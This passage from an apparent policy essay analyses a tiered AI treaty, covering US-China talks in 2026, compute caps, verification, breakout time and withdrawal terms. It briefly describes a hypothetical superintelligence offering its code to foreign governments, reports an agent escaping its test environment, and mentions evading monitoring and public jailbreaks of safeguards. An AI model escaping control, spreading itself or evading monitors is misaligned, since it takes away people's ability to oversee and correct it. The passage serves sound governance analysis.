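Chip sales could cause similar trouble. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on sales to China, its main rival, and could find it even harder to refuse friendly buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. If it did refuse, China might eventually offer them its own chips in return for closer ties. With only two permitted states, buyers would have fewer sellers to play off against each other than in the nuclear market, provided each government controlled its many companies. This is a forecast based on the nuclear record.

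A loss of control could spread the technology. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that a superintelligent system might send copies of its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, offering them world domination. This is speculative, but if it happened, an accident in a permitted state could give the technology to states the treaty excludes.

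Supporters of a tiered treaty can reply that the leaders would share an interest in preventing all this. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have a system that can design weapons or attack its power grid. Using data on sensitive nuclear transfers, Kroenig (2009) found in *Exporting the Bomb* that a state's own strategic position affects whether it helps others towards the bomb. Kroenig has also tested the idea that states oppose nuclear weapons in any country over which they can project military power, because the weapons would constrain them there. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise his findings as showing that great powers are more likely to limit proliferation, even among their allies. The United States and China can both project power widely, so they would have reason to restrain their friends as well as their enemies.

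The nuclear record partly supports this reply. Gheorghe credits the United States and the Soviet Union with closing off the nuclear market as a route to the bomb once their relations improved. China also became more careful, and in 1997 the Clinton administration certified that China's non-proliferation policies had improved. But the cooperation that closed off the market depended on a calmer rivalry. If the United States and China kept racing, they would be less likely to sacrifice an ally or a sale to keep AI from spreading. Self-restraint could therefore make exclusion work better, as well as reduce the dangers that exclusion doesn't address.

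### How the balance depends on the size of each danger

An example with invented numbers can show how much these differences matter. Suppose that over some period misuse has a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, loss of control 6 per cent and war 3 per cent, and that the three are independent. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.96 × 0.94 × 0.97, or about 87.5 per cent, so the total risk is about 12.5 per cent.

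The first row of the table shows the results if tiering cuts the risk of misuse by three-quarters, to 1 per cent, and self-restraint by the leaders halves the risks of war and loss of control. Each of the other rows changes one of these assumptions. None of the figures is an estimate of the real danger.

| Invented assumptions | No treaty | Tiering alone | Self-restraint alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
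| Misuse 4%, loss of control 6%, war 3% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Misuse 8%, loss of control 3%, war 2% | 12.5% | 6.8% | 10.3% | 4.4% |
| Same risks as the first row, but newcomers cause a third of the loss-of-control risk, and tiering removes it | 12.5% | 7.8% | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| Same risks as the first row, but leaks mean that tiering cuts misuse only to 3% | 12.5% | 11.6% | 8.3% | 7.3% |

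With the starting numbers, self-restraint reduces risk more than tiering does, and doing both reduces it more than either alone. Tiering reduces risk more when misuse is the largest danger, or when reckless newcomers would cause much of the loss of control. With these rates of reduction, tiering is more effective than self-restraint whenever the risk of misuse is more than about two-thirds of the other two risks combined.

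Tiering loses most of its value if the technology leaks. Even without leaks, it would lose most of its value if excluding the other nuclear powers raised the risk of war from 3 to 5 per cent, because the total risk would then be 11.6 per cent.

The sum leaves out domination, because people disagree about whether a lasting dictatorship would be a catastrophe on the same scale. Counting it would probably favour self-restraint, since tiering does little to stop one of the two leaders from winning.

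## Whether the United States and China can limit themselves

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to open an emergency hotline, but had not agreed to limit what their own companies may build.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May and agreed with Xi Jinping to hold talks on AI. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with a wider aim, "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the meeting with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries.

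U.S. and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue just before Xi's return visit in September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. In public, Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

Each government then published its own account of the summit, and ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council used almost the same words, but wrote "AI" instead of "SI". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and now calls all AI "super intelligence", so the dialogue's name does not mean that the two sides are negotiating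 about systems far beyond human ability. Neither quoted passage limits AI development or obliges the two countries to keep AI from anyone else. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

The channel is also vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people have compared it to the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, nine years before they first limited their long-range missiles. That precedent suggests that an emergency line can come before limits, but that the limits may take years to follow.

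On 11 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that the new dialogue was under way, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen eight days later. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders also discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, and that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

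The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements that followed the talks, and Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. If both armed forces kept to it, the agreement could lower the danger of an automated war, but it would not affect how either country trains its models.

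The United States and China have promised less than the nuclear powers did in 1968. Article VI of the NPT requires its parties to negotiate on ending the nuclear arms race, while the September texts only commit the two governments to exchange views.

### What the companies proposed

American companies have been more willing than their government to discuss limits. Finke reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In May OpenAI supported an American-led international body on AI that would include China. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

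Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) sets out their two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

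They argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. For example, they say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment. But they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, all of which a treaty would have to settle.

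They do suggest a yardstick. It is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a huge body of writing. Before each word, the model gives a probability to every word that might come next. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N words that actually came next, then

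loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower is better.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises Pachocki's idea that each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, accepting that this would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it much better than computation alone, because much recent progress has come from using computation more efficiently.

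Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to the "speed limit" idea on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores and three objections to relying on loss, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026).

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

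Companies could also cheat easily, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. A limit that covered only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from their makers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

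Kaplan would still track loss, along with a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for legislation. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and setting a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

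These proposals show that some leading developers would accept limits if their rivals did too, which weakens the claim that limits are unthinkable in the United States. American companies hope a pact would remove their fear of being overtaken by one another, but it would not bind DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. The American companies would still fear being overtaken by Chinese ones, and only the two governments could deal with that.

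### Something to count

A limit between rivals has to apply to something both can count. Chips and large data centres are the easiest to count, but the count shows only what a country could do with them, because the same chips can train a frontier model or answer customers' questions.

Most proposals for a compute cap use training computation, which is closer to the danger but has become a poorer guide to ability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining took up 90 to 99 per cent of training computation when the European Union drafted its AI Act, and larger runs fairly reliably produced better models. Developers now also rely on distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training, which the rules often do not count. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that American, European, British and Chinese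 rules largely assumed that better AI would come from bigger pretraining runs.

This month Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took far less (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's release of its loss curves). Belfield's safety rules would begin at that threshold, so they would not have covered most of these models.

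A run of that size also wouldn't need a very large site. About 13,000 H100 chips could complete 10^26 FLOP in three months at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. With cooling and other equipment, they would need a little under 20 megawatts, perhaps a fiftieth of what the largest new data centres draw. A real secret programme would need many more chips and much more power, because developers also use chips to run experiments and produce training data. But inspectors who looked only for gigantic sites could miss the final run.

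Inspectors could measure a model's perplexity without taking a copy of the model, by bringing a secret text to the developer's building and leaving with only the score. They would still have to know that the developer had given them its best model and had not deliberately worsened the score. The two countries would also have to agree on the text, including how much of it should be in Chinese.

No single count is adequate, so a workable limit would probably combine several. A cap on the chips each country may use for AI development would be hard to evade on a large scale, and inspections of big training runs would show how each country was using its chips.

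### Ways to check

Each government can already learn a good deal without the other's consent. Satellites can spot large data centres and the power stations that feed them. Sales records show roughly where chips go, and spies fill in some of the gaps. Each can also test models that the other country's companies release. CAISI has done this with Chinese models, and published weights make it easier.

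None of this reveals much about models that stay inside a company. Anthropic's charts of 4 December included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A Chinese analyst who had tested only Anthropic's public models would have underestimated the company, and an American analyst could make the same mistake about DeepSeek.

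Closer checks need cooperation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely separate ways to check projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Their coverage overlaps, so a cheat would have to defeat several at once. But in 2025 many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent. That December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. Installing it was optional, so it would help honest owners show compliance more than it would expose smugglers.

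McBride and Thierer doubt that any company or government would give inspectors the access they would need to models, data and code. How much access that is depends on the rule. To check a cap on computation, inspectors mainly need to know how much the chips did. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed a method that works roughly like this:

1. While a model trains, the chips occasionally store a digital fingerprint of it.
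2. The developer gives inspectors a record of the run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the model.
3. The inspectors repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results with the fingerprints.

If the trusted computer stayed in the developer's building, the inspectors could learn only whether the record was true. They could then confirm that the run stayed under the cap without learning the developer's methods. The scheme covers only chips that the inspectors know about, so it also needs a reliable count of chips.

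A rule about what a model can do is harder to check in this way. Testers would have to use the model extensively, and its owner would most want to keep the most alarming results secret. McBride and Thierer's objection is therefore much stronger against limits on ability than against limits on quantity.

The United States and China could now verify compliance with a cap on very large data centres fairly well, and with a cap on individual training runs only partly. Developing better methods is mostly an engineering problem, but nobody has yet shown that they work between rivals.

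### Time to react

Arms controllers use the term "breakout time" for how long a cheat needs to turn a violation into a weapon. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed for about a year. Detection is useful only if the other side can respond within that time.

Breakout could take much less time for the United States and China because they already own frontier data centres and could start a forbidden training run on the day they decided to. If training took three months and inspectors noticed after two, the other country would have one month to respond.

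The parties could gain time in two ways. They could keep some of their chips switched off under seal, so that a cheat would have to break the seals before using them. They could also set the cap well below the level they fear. If a dangerous model took ten times as much computation as the cap allowed, the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite would erase that margin in about two years, so the parties would have to keep lowering the cap.

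### Terms for a leader and a follower

China trails the United States in AI, and each kind of limit would affect the gap differently. In its last direct estimate, Epoch AI put the gap at seven months, but it may now be smaller.

If both countries accepted the same ceiling somewhat above the current American frontier, American companies would reach it first and Chinese companies some months later. The United States would give up its lead in return for assurance that China could not pass it. If each country instead froze its AI at its present level, the United States would keep its lead for as long as the treaty lasted, and China would have to accept second place in a technology it regards as vital.

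The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal limits, allowing the United States, Britain and Japan battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan accepted the smaller share, came to resent it, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. A shared ceiling therefore looks more durable than an unequal one, although it is harder to get the United States to accept. American negotiators might accept it more easily if they already expected the American lead to shrink, and the evidence from 2026 gives them some reason to expect that.

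### Clauses that could restrain the leaders

A tiered treaty could require self-restraint in at least five ways. They differ most in who would have the power to enforce them.

| Clause | Who could enforce it | Most likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to negotiate | Excluded states, through review conferences or a court | The talks produce nothing |
| Numerical cap | Each leader, using inspections of the other | Better methods make the number meaningless |
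| Limit triggered by a dangerous ability | Testers whom both leaders trust | The tests miss the ability or find it too late |
| Matched pause | Each leader, by threatening to restart | Suspicion, or a rush when the pause ends |
| Excluded states' duties lapse if the leaders break theirs | Excluded states, mainly those that make chip equipment | The penalty spreads the technology |

A promise to negotiate is the easiest clause to agree on and the weakest. Article VI of the NPT did little to restrain the superpowers while they wanted to race. Drafters of an AI treaty could improve on it by naming a subject and a date, as the NPT's members did for the test ban. They could also let an international court hear complaints, but the United States and China have avoided giving courts that power in the nuclear field and would probably do so again.

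A numerical cap gives each side a definite limit to check, but better algorithms would allow more capable AI under the same cap. Unless the treaty also restricted research, as MIRI's draft does, the permitted states would have to cut the cap by about two-thirds every year just to keep AI capabilities constant. Any party could then block a cut by refusing to agree to it, so the cuts would need to happen automatically unless both leaders voted to stop them.

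Finke suggests that limits could apply directly to what an AI system can do, such as copy itself without help, do a large share of today's intellectual work, or carry out cyberattacks of a certain severity. These limits would not need regular adjustment, since they would target the danger itself rather than a stand-in for it. Several AI companies already have internal policies of this kind. But nobody has defined the levels precisely enough to hold up against a developer who wants to stay just below them, and tests come after training, when the system already exists.

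Test results also depend on how hard people try to break a model's safeguards. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A model that passed an official test in a government laboratory could likewise seem safer than it is. Each leader would also have to trust the other's testers. Amodei suggests giving evaluators the same access as employees, which is demanding even within one country, and it is hard to imagine Anthropic giving Chinese officials that access. Each country's testers might instead share only whether a model passed or failed, but each government could then protect its own companies.

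A matched pause needs a shorter written agreement. One country stops training models beyond some level and promises not to resume as long as the other also holds off. The only enforcement is the threat to resume. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried this with nuclear tests, which they stopped in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. In September 1961 the Soviet Union abruptly began a large series of tests, which it had been able to prepare while the others waited.

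An AI pause could fail in the same way. Developers could keep improving their algorithms, buying chips and preparing data, then move ahead very fast when the pause ended. OpenAI's pause in September shows that a company can stop for a while, but it stopped alone and knew when it would start again. A pause between governments would be more useful as a temporary step toward firmer limits, for instance while inspectors tested their methods, than as a lasting limit. If either side failed to use the time for safety research, both would reach the same danger later.

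Under the last clause, excluded states would give up frontier AI only while the permitted states kept to their own limits. If an independent panel found a serious breach, the excluded states' duties would lapse. This would give them the lasting influence that the NPT's non-nuclear members lost in 1995.

Most excluded states could not use the freedom a breach would give them. A breach would bring Kenya or Peru no closer to building a frontier model. The few states that could build one would make the race more crowded, which is what the treaty exists to prevent. Carrying out the threat would punish the United States and China by increasing the danger to everyone, so they might not believe it.

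A narrower version looks more credible. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control many of the chokepoints that Belfield lists. In a tiered treaty they would agree to withhold chips and equipment from other excluded states, and they could also promise to stop supplying any American or Chinese programme that broke its limit. This penalty would slow the offender without creating new AI powers. However, it would work only if governments that rely on the United States for their defence were willing to apply it to American companies, and it would weaken as China learned to make more of its own equipment.

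These clauses are compatible, and one could fill gaps in another. A cap on chips could hold for years while testers improved their methods, and an AI ability that alarmed both governments could trigger a pause. But any combination that relies on the permitted states to report on their own compliance will be weaker than a single limit that the other side can check.

### Leaving the treaty

If a leading country can drop a limit at short notice, its rival has little reason to rely on that limit. Yet a great power would be unlikely to sign an agreement it could never leave. Finke surveyed eight earlier agreements and found that none defined the conditions for ending it once it had succeeded. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

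| Treaty | Length | Notice needed to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years, then until notice | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| NPT, 1968 | 25 years, then made permanent | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Permanent | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| START I, 1991 | 15 years, extendable | Six months | Expired in 2009 |
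| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to five | Three months | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |

(Finke's own list gives six months for the NPT, but Article X says three.)

Finke recommends a five-year term for an AI compute cap that would bind the NATO members and China. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. Finke models the proposal on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew what measures to take. Unlike the convention, the AI agreement would impose restrictions from the first day, because AI develops much faster than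 the ozone layer thinned.

Under a fixed term, developers who expected the agreement to lapse would prepare for its end, and companies would concentrate their lobbying on the renewal vote. But a fixed term also has an advantage for a tiered treaty. If renewal needed the consent of a majority of the excluded states, those states would regain every five years the influence that the NPT's members had only in 1995.

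Finke also recommends letting a party withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The reasoning is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, has obtained enough chips to match the permitted limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest builders had put up a frontier data centre in about four months, so members would have that long to react. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements.

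The calculation works less well if the country leaving is the United States or China. Both already have their data centres, so the departing state would not need the four months to build them, and its rival would have to decide in that time whether to race as well. A leader that had secretly prepared its next model could announce its withdrawal, wait four months and train the model in three more, giving the follower at most seven months' warning. Longer notice would give the follower more time, but it would make cheating more attractive to a leader in a hurry. Requiring inspections to continue throughout the notice period would help with both problems.

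Notice matters only if a state gives it. Finke assumes that the members could not shut down one another's AI, so the main reason to comply would be that a violation would damage a country's reputation. Some researchers propose a stronger arrangement in which the parties collectively hold the digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. This would make the limits far harder to break. It would also let Beijing shut down American data centres and Washington shut down Chinese ones. Neither is likely to accept this until it fears AI more than it fears giving the other that power.

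A tiered treaty that kept other states far from the frontier would remove one reason for the United States or China to withdraw. Finke includes the right to withdraw mainly because an outsider might catch up, and would omit it if no outsider had a realistic chance. When the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty, President George W. Bush argued that it kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". A limit between two great powers thus ended partly because of countries outside the treaty. Keeping other states behind would not help with disputes between the United States and China themselves. Russia, for example, suspended New START while accusing the United States of breaking it.
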